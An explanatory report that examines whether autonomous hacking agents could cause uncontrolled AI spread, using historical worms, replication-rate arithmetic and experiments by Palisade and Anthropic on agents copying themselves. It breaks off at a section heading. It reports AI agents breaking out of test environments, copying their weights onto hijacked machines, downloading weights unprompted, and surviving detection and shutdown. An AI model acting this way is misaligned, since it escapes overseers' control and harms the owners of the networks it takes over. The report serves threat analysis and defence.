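# Are autonomous hacking agents the likeliest narrow route to uncontrolled AI spread?

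## What is an autonomous hacking agent, and what would uncontrolled spread be?

An autonomous hacking agent is an AI system that finds weaknesses in computer systems and uses them to gain access, working through many steps without a person approving each one. Security firms use early versions to test their customers' defences, and state-backed hackers have used them in real attacks. Some forecasters think the first AI system to spread beyond anyone's control will be a hacking agent that is good at little else, and that a state, a criminal group or a careless developer will release it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, gave a related warning that a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

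### How a language model becomes an agent

An autonomous hacking agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, the model can describe how to break into a server but cannot interact with one. An agent can, because it has tools and permission to use them. Belfer Center's *The Rise of Agentic AI* similarly distinguishes models that only produce content from systems that start actions with little human oversight.

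A fairly ordinary program called the scaffolding connects the model to its tools. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe how it worked in the agents they built at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The scaffolding first sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its chosen action, such as a command to run. The scaffolding reads that text, runs the command on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and adds the command and its result to what the model will read next. Then the cycle repeats. The same loop becomes a hacking agent if it is given access to a network and the goal of breaking into it. Because the model sees every result, the agent can recognize a failed attempt and try something else, which a fixed script can do only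 where its author foresaw the failure.

The agent looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. Attackers prize zero-days, but most rely instead on published flaws that somebody has neglected to patch.

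A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* explains that a traditional worm carries one exploit or a fixed set of them, so the right patches stop it. In an AI worm, a language model chooses how to attack each new target, and a patch closes only one of the ways in. A botnet is a network of compromised devices that someone can control as a group, for instance to send spam or flood a website with traffic.

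### Why the model needs somewhere to run

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running it, called inference, requires a computer that can hold the weights in memory and do a very large amount of arithmetic for every few letters of output. In practice, this means using graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces that to 15 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, but a home router or security camera could not load even the compressed version. The uncompressed model is more than a hundred thousand times the size of the 2017 NotPetya worm, which took up a few hundred kilobytes, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber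 and Lazar, 2025).

To spread, an agent needs computers that can run its model, and a machine it breaks into may not be able to. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists model size, memory and processing power as potentially severe limits on agents hosted in a botnet. One way around this is to spread only the scaffolding, which sends queries to a model elsewhere, but whoever controls that server or account can then cut the agent off. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes an experimental AI worm built by a group from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge. The worm ran its model on hijacked GPU machines, and infected devices too weak to run it sent their queries to those machines. Dubber and Lazar consider splitting one model across many computers in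 different places. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would degrade it, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years.

An agent's ability to spread also depends on access to its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and customers only send it text and receive answers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes tests of both kinds by Palisade Research, a lab that studies AI hacking. Agents built on open-weight models copied their own weights to the computers they broke into. Agents built on Claude and GPT had no access to their weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model on the target instead, which meant that the model being copied was not the one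 that did the hacking.

### Three conditions for uncontrolled spread

A replica is a working copy of the agent on a new machine that can act and copy itself in turn. Uncontrolled spread means that replicas multiply, they persist after people try to remove them, and no operator, developer or authority can direct or stop them.

The reproduction number, R, a measure also used in epidemiology, is the average number of new replicas that one replica makes before it is removed. If a replica makes *b* copies a day and survives for *L* days, then R = *b* × *L*. The population grows while targets remain if R is above 1, and dies out if R is below 1. For example, if R is 0.8, a single replica leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 replicas in total, including itself.

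The same formula shows why persistence is a separate condition. If a replica makes one copy every two days and survives for ten days, R is 5. If defenders learn to find and wipe replicas within a day, R drops to 0.5, even though the agent is as skilled as before. Fast early growth is therefore weak evidence of persistence, because defenders have not yet responded. Persistence also doesn't require constant growth. A few copies on forgotten machines are enough if they can start spreading again later. Dubber and Lazar worry about this with an agent scattered across many networks, because no single seizure of hardware would eliminate it.

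The third condition concerns whether anyone can still direct or stop the agent, rather than whether anyone can clean up its copies. An operator may have a command channel or an off switch, and a company may be able to cut off the model that the replicas depend on. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises a September 2026 report in which the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* separates research on alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended, from research on outside controls and security. The third condition is about outside control. An agent with thoroughly bad goals therefore doesn't meet it if someone can still switch the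 agent off, and neither does a criminal botnet that has survived for years under its owner's orders.

Suppose an extortion gang releases a hacking agent on a Friday evening against firms that run an outdated backup program. The agent carries an open-weight model and finds servers with suitable processors, and by Sunday night there are 300 replicas. To collect its ransom and keep track of its software, the gang has made every replica fetch orders from one server each hour and shut down if no answer comes. On Monday the gang orders the replicas to leave hospitals alone, and they do. On Tuesday the police seize the server, and within an hour the replicas have stopped. By the end of the week the firms have wiped the machines and patched the backup program, and no copy reappears. The damage may be enormous, but the agent meets only the first condition, because it has multiplied but remained under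 control. If the gang had left out the hourly check, and the replicas had moved on to other flaws as the firms closed the first one, this might have been the start of uncontrolled spread.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses this attack as its running example. It separates breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which it treats as still hypothetical. Uncontrolled spread, in the sense used here, belongs with full escape.

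### Where the idea comes from

METR, then called ARC Evals, put the idea into its current form in July 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
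- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The list excludes an AI stealing its own weights from its developer, so that the threshold would still be informative if a person had already leaked or stolen the weights.

They then gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. The tasks, all meant to be easier than ARA itself, ranged from searching a computer for a password to obtaining a student's login through a fake email (the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the messages). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the email task, the agent carefully researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents, which used models from early 2023, were "far from capable of ARA", but warned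 that the tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

Hacking played a small part in this first version, in which cybercrime was one possible source of income for buying computers. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Anthropic's interpretation of ARA, which included exploiting software vulnerabilities, accumulating resources and deceiving humans. An agent that hacks into computers and uses them instead of buying its own is a small extension of this idea.

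In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar argued that most writing on loss of control focused on superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, although a much less capable system might be enough to cause it. A military cyber agent could consist of specialised parts, such as one to research targets and another to write malicious code, with a planning component directing them. They thought that nearly all the parts existed in some form, and that the planner was the weak one.

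*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, coins the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for a system that can plan and carry out a long attack without human supervision, against networks that people are actively defending. It must at least match an operation by ten experienced hackers who work for several months and spend up to $1 million. This is the middle level of a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and roughly the level of the large ransomware gangs. The scale runs from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a major power that commits a thousand people and $1 billion to one operation. A HACCA must also be able to keep itself going, which the report breaks down into five tactics. From a rough extrapolation, Ee and colleagues estimate that such systems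 will become feasible between 2028 and 2030.

They treat a HACCA as either a new tool or a new threat actor. As a tool, it serves an operator who wants to carry out espionage, theft or sabotage faster and with fewer people. If the operator can no longer direct, change or shut it down, it becomes a threat actor, a separate party to the conflict. The software may be identical in both cases. A HACCA is also different from a spreading agent. The Toronto group's worm copied itself across a laboratory network using a small model, although it was far below the HACCA threshold. An agent well above the threshold could spend months inside one ministry's network without ever copying itself.

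### The claim in four premises

A narrow system is strong in one field and weak or untested in most others. This report examines the claim that, among such systems, hacking agents are the most likely route to uncontrolled spread. The claim rests on four premises.

1. Hacking skill is arriving ahead of general competence. Palisade Research, in The Decoder's account, counts hacking among the areas in which AI agents are improving fastest. Dubber and Lazar add a reason why a limited system might cope: traffic on a network follows published rules and comes with its own labels, so the agent has far less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield.

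2. Hacking itself supplies the computers needed for spread. Most other specialised systems would need money or a human helper to obtain a second machine. A hacking agent gets one by doing what it is good at, provided that enough of the machines within its reach can run the model or can connect to one that does.

3. Many actors want such agents. Dubber and Lazar expect states to seek them as a means of coercion, and smaller powers to see in them a deterrent that could strike back even after the government had fallen. There is a technical motive as well, which *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* sets out: messages between an attacker and a program inside the victim's network can give the program away, so an agent that needs few orders is safer to use. In the United States, an analysis in Just Security finds the government probably open to private firms running AI cyber operations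 on its behalf.

4. Control could slip after release. An operator who wants an agent that works without orders and survives attempts to remove it is asking for something that will be hard to call back. Ee and colleagues think that malfunction or sabotage could end the operator's control for good, and Dubber and Lazar add the possibility that an agent breaks out before anyone has decided to use it. If this premise is false, the other three lead to a very capable botnet that still has an owner.

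## What do earlier computer worms show about spread beyond intent?

People have been losing control of self-copying programs since 1988, and in the best-known cases the programs couldn't plan or learn from a failed attempt. Their makers ranged from a graduate student to a military intelligence service. Some were horrified by what they had released, while others probably accepted the extra damage, or lost interest in a program that kept spreading without them.

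### The Morris worm

In autumn 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how poor security was on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, most at universities and research centres. He wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. The worm therefore had to use little computing time and keep to one copy per machine, since several copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm.

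Before installing itself on a computer, the Morris worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes" response to keep the worm out, so he had it install itself anyway every seventh time it got a "yes". He expected the extra copies to be harmless because shutting down a computer killed the worm, and most computers were shut down every week or two.

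Morris's rule left him little margin, as the formula R = *b* × *L* shows. Suppose every vulnerable computer already has a copy. With a perfect check for existing copies, *b* is zero and growth stops. Under his rule, a copy that contacts *a* infected computers a day makes *a*/7 further copies a day. If it survives for a week, R = (*a*/7) × 7 = *a*, so the number of copies keeps growing as long as each one contacts more than one infected computer a day. The actual contact rate must have been far higher, since machines began to clog within hours.

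Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, who helped analyze the worm at MIT, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that the check itself was also faulty. If several copies reached a clean computer within seconds of each other, all but one could become exempt from later checks. Extra copies slowed the computer, which could make it miss the check's time limit and let in more copies. A copy that lost the check still went through another round of collecting targets and guessing passwords before quitting. Computers with several copies also attacked others faster. The overload made people notice the worm, which Eichin and Rochlis consider critical to its failure.

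The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, but the evidence for that figure is thin. GAO (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that nobody had made an official count. Press accounts had apparently taken an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected and applied that rate to all 60,000 computers on the internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections, or roughly 2% to 5%. He put the total cost somewhere between $100,000 and $10 million. Most of that was staff time, because the worm destroyed no files.

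When Morris saw how fast his worm was multiplying, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Many sites turned off their email because the worm was coming in through a flaw in the mail program. But the worm had three other ways in, and the shutdown made matters worse by delaying some critical messages by up to twenty hours.

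A small group of university programmers ended the outbreak. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, records that a team at Berkeley published stopgap measures in under 12 hours, and patches for all the flaws about a day after the release. By the second evening most sites were clean. The worm ran on only two families of computer and had no other way in once administrators closed the first four. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that he had never meant to cause damage, but the Second Circuit held that the prosecution had to prove only that he meant to break in, not that he meant to cause damage.

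### Weapons that left their targets

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was far more carefully designed, and was meant to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains why a weapon with such a specific target had to be a worm. Technicians program the controllers in such a plant from computers that normally have no internet connection, so the attackers could not count on controlling Stuxnet remotely as it neared its target. It had to carry all its instructions and copy itself across local networks and on USB sticks until it reached the right machine.

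Stuxnet's makers built in several limits. A copy on a USB stick erased itself after three infections, and no copy would infect anything after 24 June 2012. The sabotage code looked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Stuxnet still spread widely. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran, and had seen traffic from more than 155 countries. The count covered only computers that could contact the worm's control servers, and Iran had probably blocked those connections in August.

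The analysts could partly retrace the spread because each copy of the worm contained a record of the computers it had passed through. They traced 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one of these, somebody had plugged the same infected USB stick into three computers. The worm then spread through 1,800 network domains, apparently because the organisations exchanged files and equipment with their partners.

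It's less clear that this went against the makers' wishes. Symantec calls the additional infections unintentional, but also suggests that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach the target. Symantec later found an earlier version of Stuxnet, in circulation by November 2007, that spread only through infected project files for the software that programs the controllers. The makers therefore had a more contained design and moved to a more aggressive one, which supports the second reading. The worm did little harm to bystanders, since it tampered only with equipment that matched its target. Patches, the redirection of its control servers and finally its built-in end date stopped the spread.

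NotPetya, which had no such restraint, struck computers in Ukraine and several other countries on 27 June 2017, encrypting their data and demanding $300 in bitcoin. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* notes that the demand was a disguise and that the attack was the latest in a series against Ukraine. The attackers had hidden the program in updates to a Ukrainian accounting package. Once inside a company that used the package, NotPetya spread by itself through the internal network, which in a multinational such as the shipping firm Maersk extended around the world. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas.

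It is unknown whether the attackers wanted to hurt foreign companies. They chose an entry point that favored targets in Ukraine, but nothing in the program kept it from spreading to other countries. It stopped spreading quickly, partly because it wrecked most computers soon after infecting them, which left them unable to infect others. In the formula, *b* was very high for a short time and *L* was tiny.

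### Worms that nobody was steering

Six weeks before NotPetya, a ransomware worm called WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It attacked any computer it could reach that still had the flaw, and within days it disrupted British hospitals along with companies and public bodies in some 150 countries. The United States and Britain later attributed the worm to North Korea.

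Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the WannaCry worm's spread by accident. Each new copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and carried on only if it got no answer. Hutchins noticed the address in the code and registered it to track the infections, without knowing that this would stop the spread. It is uncertain why the worm's makers included the check. One common explanation is that it was a clumsy way to detect whether a researcher was running the program in a test environment, where every address may appear to answer.

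Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, had no comparable weakness. It infected millions of computers, again through a flaw for which a patch already existed. A coalition of security companies and internet authorities worked to block the web addresses the worm would use to fetch new instructions. Its makers used it briefly in 2009 to install spam software and fake antivirus programs, then seem to have abandoned it. Cutting off the instructions left the worm with no one controlling it but did not remove it, and copies kept spreading among unpatched machines for years.

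Of all these worms, Conficker came closest to uncontrolled spread. It multiplied, it persisted through a large effort to remove it, and in its later years nobody was directing it. It did fairly little harm in those years, because a program that only copies itself and waits for commands is mostly a nuisance when none come. An agent with its own goals might do more harm. Conficker survived because people never patched the flaw it exploited, and its survival owed little to clever design. Stuxnet was still using the same flaw in 2010.

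Mirai spread beyond its makers' control in a different way. In 2016 it assembled a botnet from home routers, internet-connected cameras and similar devices by trying factory-set passwords. Its makers wanted to knock gaming servers and websites offline by flooding them with traffic. That autumn one of them published the source code, so anyone could build a version. In October an attack on Sony's PlayStation Network also hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites' addresses. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Amazon, PayPal, Reddit, Twitter and others became unreachable for many people in the United States and parts of Europe.

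Internet providers had some success in containing Mirai by warning customers and restricting infected connections to a short list of safe sites. Its three makers pleaded guilty in 2017, but other criminals kept releasing new botnets based on the code, and police were still taking down descendants years later. Each of these botnets had an owner who could direct it, so none was out of control in the strict sense. But nobody could take back the code, just as nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

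### What an adaptive agent would change

A worm evidently doesn't need general ability to spread further than its makers intended. The first part of Morris's worm to run on a new computer was 99 lines of code. People mostly went wrong by failing to predict the spread. They misjudged how often copies would meet, or didn't care where a partner's USB stick or a company's network might lead. These cases are good evidence for the premise that control can be lost after release, but they don't support the premise that AI hacking skill is arriving early. They also weaken any suggestion that escape would be a new kind of event. If an AI worm is to be worse than earlier worms, the difference has to come from what happens after it escapes.

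Earlier worms had two limits here. They stalled when defenders closed their way in, and a person had to write the next version. Stuxnet shows how much the second limit matters. Symantec guessed that building and testing it might have taken five to ten core developers six months. Its makers added a new way of spreading to the March 2010 version, which accounted for 69% of the infections the analysts could trace, although they warned that their samples might be skewed. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, makes a similar point in Engadget. Mirai worked on many kinds of device, but somebody had to adapt it for each new type of chip, even if only by recompiling it.

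An adaptive agent would remove the second limit. When one way in failed, it could immediately look for another without waiting for its maker, who might be in prison or have lost interest. Bailey thinks automating this work is what's new about AI worms, though he is unconvinced by Anthropic's published demonstration. He expects automation to change the costs of attack and defence rather than make new kinds of attack possible.

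The first limit would remain, and Bailey expects that misbehaving agents will "have a hard time" against well-secured devices. But defenders could no longer get a complete list of the ways in by studying a captured copy. The Morris worm posed a milder version of this problem. It had four ways in, so repairing the mail program helped only in combination with other fixes, and programmers needed a day to find and close them all. An agent could have an open-ended number of ways in, and many would stay open for a long time. GAO reported that several manufacturers had still not supplied patches more than a month after the Morris worm, and Conficker spread for years through unpatched machines.

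An agent might also avoid some of the mistakes that ended earlier outbreaks. Morris's worm could not detect that it was overloading the computers it ran on. A program that reads the results of its actions could detect the overload and make fewer copies, which would slow its growth but might let it survive much longer. Experts told GAO that even a slightly improved version of the 1988 worm could have stayed hidden for weeks.

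Mirai could run on a security camera and Conficker on any neglected office PC. A hacking agent is more adaptable, but it also needs access to its model, and a machine's owner may notice the heavy processor use.

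## What must an agent do to spread and survive without its operator?

A hacking agent without an operator has to do all the work itself, including tasks a person might otherwise handle, such as renting servers, paying bills and restarting the operation after the police shut it down. The HACCA report points out that human help leaves traces that could identify the operator, which gives operators a reason to hand more of the work to the agent.

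### From the first target to the next copy

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic divided a model's spread into five steps, described in the Czech news report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* from Centrum.cz. The model finds a target on the network, gains the right to run code there, transfers its weights and supporting software, gets inference running, and tries to repeat the process from the new machine. To survive attempts to remove it, an agent must also keep its replicas running, coordinate them, replace the ones it loses and adapt when its methods stop working.

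Finding a target is harder for an AI agent than for an ordinary worm, because the agent may need a machine with a powerful GPU as well as a flaw it can exploit. Suppose one reachable machine in 50 has such a flaw, one in 1,000 has a suitable GPU, and the two are unrelated. Then only one machine in 50,000 would have both. These figures are invented, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, also expect finding targets to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In the Palisade Research experiments they describe, the researchers told the agent which machine to attack.

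Gaining access often takes more than one step. A flaw in a website may let an agent read the site's database but not install software on the computer that runs the site, so the agent has to find a password or a second flaw that gives it broader permissions. If that computer is too weak to run the agent's model, the agent must reach a stronger one through the network or find a way to run the model elsewhere.

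A complete replica consists of the weights, the scaffolding and the instructions that set the goal. The agent has to transfer all three, install the software that runs the model, start it and check that it answers. The weights of the largest model that Palisade's agents copied were about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it. A model that answers questions becomes a replica only once something sets it to work on the next target. In most of Palisade's runs, the researchers' own software did this.

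The replica then has to keep working through restarts, updates and full disks. It also has to avoid detection by the machine's owner and security software long enough to make further copies.

Replicas that don't coordinate waste effort on machines that other replicas already control, as the Morris worm's copies did, and each has to rediscover what the others have learned. But if replicas do coordinate, an investigator can follow their messages from one to the next.

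Owners will wipe some infected machines and retire others, so the agent has to keep repeating the chain to maintain its numbers. It also needs new ways in as firms patch the old ones. A model can adapt somewhat without being retrained. Centrum.cz reports that when Anthropic's researchers let a small model pass notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The notes helped the model cope with unfamiliar hardware, which is easier than coping with defenders, who change their methods in response.

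Because each step depends on the one before, the success rates multiply. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an agent that succeeded about 80% of the time at finding vulnerabilities, 53% at exploiting them and 88% at copying itself, which gives a success rate of about 37% for the whole attack.

Two published frameworks divide the same work differently. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers four domains: obtaining model weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources, and persistence. The HACCA report lists five tactics for keeping an operation going and treats skill at breaking into networks as a separate requirement.

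| Step | RepliBench domain | HACCA tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target and gain access | No domain of its own | Separate offensive skills |
| Obtain a machine that can run a model | Obtaining resources | Acquire compute and financial resources |
| Install a working replica | Obtaining weights; replicating onto compute | Establish and maintain infrastructure |
| Keep it running | Persistence | Establish and maintain infrastructure; evade detection and shutdown |
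| Coordinate copies | Persistence | Coordinate, command and control |
| Replace what is lost | Replicating onto compute | Adaptation and capability improvement, which includes starting more copies |
| Adapt | No domain of its own | Adaptation and capability improvement |

Several of RepliBench's tasks suit an AI that has to steal its own weights and buy its own computers. In one, the agent signs up for a cloud computing account. In another, it has to fool an identity check with a fake photo ID, which no model managed in 2025. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, while one that can do them all still might not manage the whole chain. The first claim is weaker for hacking agents, because one built on an open-weight model already has its weights and can take over computers that somebody else pays for, so it could fail the account and ID tasks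 and still spread.

Air and colleagues credit METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model with defining a distinct class of autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent that rents servers with money from fraud would fit that description just as well as one that hacks into servers.

### Where the model runs

An agent that carries its own open weights is the most self-sufficient. Once the transfer is complete, a replica can work without any outside service, so no company can cut it off. But it needs powerful hardware. Palisade's largest open-weight model ran on two H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, and the smaller ones ran on a single A100, an older chip. Renting such machines costs between $1 and $8 an hour, so a criminal could easily afford the first one. Finding more to break into is harder, since Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of internet-facing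 servers have suitable GPUs. They add that the smaller models could run on high-end consumer graphics cards, so some home computers could host them too.

Such replicas would also be easy to notice. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a paper on how models might reproduce and evolve, likewise considers a current model's attempts to spread covertly easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. But Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and busy GPUs are routine at organisations that work with AI. Those organisations also own many of the suitable machines, so the agent might be hardest to notice where it could run best.

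An agent could also copy itself without the model weights and have each replica call a commercial model over the internet. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The text files that define such an agent total about 50 kilobytes, making them over two million times smaller than Palisade's 119-gigabyte model. Almost any computer could host the agent, and the agent could use a better model than any it could copy.

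The weakness of this design is the account, which someone has to pay for or steal. If every replica depends on one provider that can recognise their queries, that provider can stop them all. Using several providers would make the replicas harder to stop, because each provider would have to recognise them separately.

The Toronto group's worm used hijacked GPU machines to run the model for weaker devices. An agent built this way can enter a network through a camera too weak to run a model, and attack other machines from there.

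A worm of this design eventually stops if each strong machine leads, on average, to fewer than one new strong machine before its owner wipes it, however many cameras the worm has infected. If it holds 20 GPU servers and 2,000 weak devices, wiping the servers also disables the weak devices, unless they can find another model to query. Owners of GPU servers are also more likely than camera owners to have security staff.

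### Copying faster than defenders remove

Nobody knows the daily copying rate, the *b* in R = *b* × *L*, for an AI agent in real networks. But there are laboratory measurements, so it helps to split *b* in two:

R = *s* × *f* × *L*

Here *s* is the number of new replicas per replica per day in the laboratory, *f* is the fraction of that rate the agent achieves in real networks, and *L* is still the mean number of days before removal.

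The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop for Palisade's agent built on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. If each replica starts on a new target as soon as it finishes with the last, *s* is 1,440/50, or about 29. If replicas last a day on average, R is 29 × *f*, and the population grows only if *f* exceeds about 3.5%. If they last an hour, *L* is 1/24 and *f* must exceed about 83%. The agent could therefore lose about 96% of its laboratory speed and still spread if defenders took a day to remove each copy, but only about 17% if they took an hour.

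The value of 29 is probably too high, because it counts only the time spent on successful attempts. When Palisade tested this model on a single target, a third of its attempts, excluding refusals, produced a working replica. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, *s* falls to about 9.6. Replicas that last a day would then need an *f* above 10%. Replicas that last an hour would die out even under laboratory conditions, since R would be 0.4. Attacking several targets at once could make up some of the difference.

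Real networks would reduce *f* because the agent would have to search for its targets, some attacks would fail against better defences, and many connections would be slower. The targets in Palisade's tests each had a single easy flaw and none of the usual protective layers, so Palisade's results give little indication of what *f* would be on a real network.

*L* is easier to guess, but only roughly. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intrusion. If *L* were ten days and *s* were 29, the agent would need an *f* of only 0.35%. But most intruders don't copy a hundred gigabytes of weights onto a server and keep its GPU busy, and a company that notices its GPU is unavailable might act within hours.

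### Palisade's simulator

Palisade has published a simulator of how agents would spread if they were as effective in the real world as in its tests. It uses the measured times and success rates, lets every copy make further copies, and sets no limit on the supply of targets. According to The Decoder, a simulated agent built on Claude Opus reached 13,000 replicas within twelve hours.

Growing from one replica to 13,000 in 12 hours takes about 13.7 doublings (log₂ 13,000), or one about every 53 minutes. That is close to the 50 minutes per hop for Qwen 3.6, but the 53-minute figure is for a different model.

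If growth continued at that rate, there would be 169 million replicas after 24 hours and more than 2 trillion after 36, which is far more than the number of computers in the world. Targets would run out much sooner. If 1,000 servers were both vulnerable and powerful enough, the simulated population would fill them in under nine hours and then stop growing. Palisade calls its result an upper limit. The simulation shows that copying time alone would not limit such an agent for long, but it can't show how many machines the agent could take over.

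### A slow case

Anthropic's October 2026 study examined a much slower kind of spread through cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, and the 15 together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

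If setting up a new copy takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, it would take about 71 hours, or three days, at 0.39 tokens a second. That is at the fast end of Anthropic's estimate for the model of 71 to 150 hours.

An existing botnet is a guide to how many boxes are within reach. Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. In groups of 15, these could hold 120,000 copies of the model. Growing from one copy to 120,000 takes about 17 doublings, which would take 51 days at three days per doubling or about 106 days at 150 hours per doubling.

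The calculation rests on some generous assumptions:

- breaking into 15 new boxes and transferring the weights takes no time;
- every attempt works, and nobody cleans or unplugs a box;
- boxes in different homes work together as fast as boxes on one local network;
- the model is good enough to do the job.

As of October 2026, models that fit on such machines can do some of the steps but not the whole sequence. The only open-weight model that completed it in Anthropic's tests was GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each target. Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion weights could complete the sequence by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate.

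Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take some 6,300 agent-years, even at the faster 28-hour set-up time for a smaller model. But the copies would share that work, and 100,000 of them working at once would finish in about 23 days. Its stronger objection is that a botnet of that size would supply only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, so the population of copies could be very large and still not be able to do much.

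Such a population might still be hard to remove, because many owners of infected boxes don't know anything is wrong. Suppose a box stays infected for 60 days on average. If each copy makes one new copy every three days, *s* is 1/3 and *s* × *L* is 20, so the agent needs an *f* above 5%. The threshold is similar for the fast agent whose replicas last a day.

But each copy needs 15 boxes and stops working if any one of them drops out. If each box lasts 60 days on average and they fail independently, the first failure comes after about four days. R could then be no higher than 1.33, and *f* would have to exceed 75%. A copy that could bring in a replacement box before it stopped working would avoid the problem, so self-repair may matter more than speed for this design.

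### When targets run out

The simulator and the 51-day figure both leave out the shrinking supply of suitable machines. As the population grows, more of its attempts reach machines that it already holds or that owners have patched. If replicas choose targets at random and *p* is the share of suitable machines no longer available, R falls to R × (1 − *p*), and growth stops when *p* reaches 1 − 1/R. An agent with a starting R of 1.5 stops growing when a third of the machines are unavailable, and one with a starting R of 5 stops at 80%.

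In the television-box example, this barely changes growth in the early weeks. With no removals, the population would occupy half the boxes, rather than all of them, after about 51 days, and 90% after about 60 days.

Whether owners fix the flaw after cleaning a machine matters more. If they don't, the machine becomes a target again, and the number of copies can level off once new copies balance removals. If they do, the number of vulnerable machines shrinks and R eventually falls below 1. An agent that could find a different flaw would then have new targets, including some of the machines its earlier copies had lost.

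## What have experiments with self-copying hacking agents shown?

In 2025, researchers showed that language models could handle separate parts of self-replication. By October 2026, agents had broken into test machines and set up working copies of themselves there, and some of those copies had then attacked the next machine. The researchers had prepared all of these machines, and no one tried to remove the agents.

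### Separate skills

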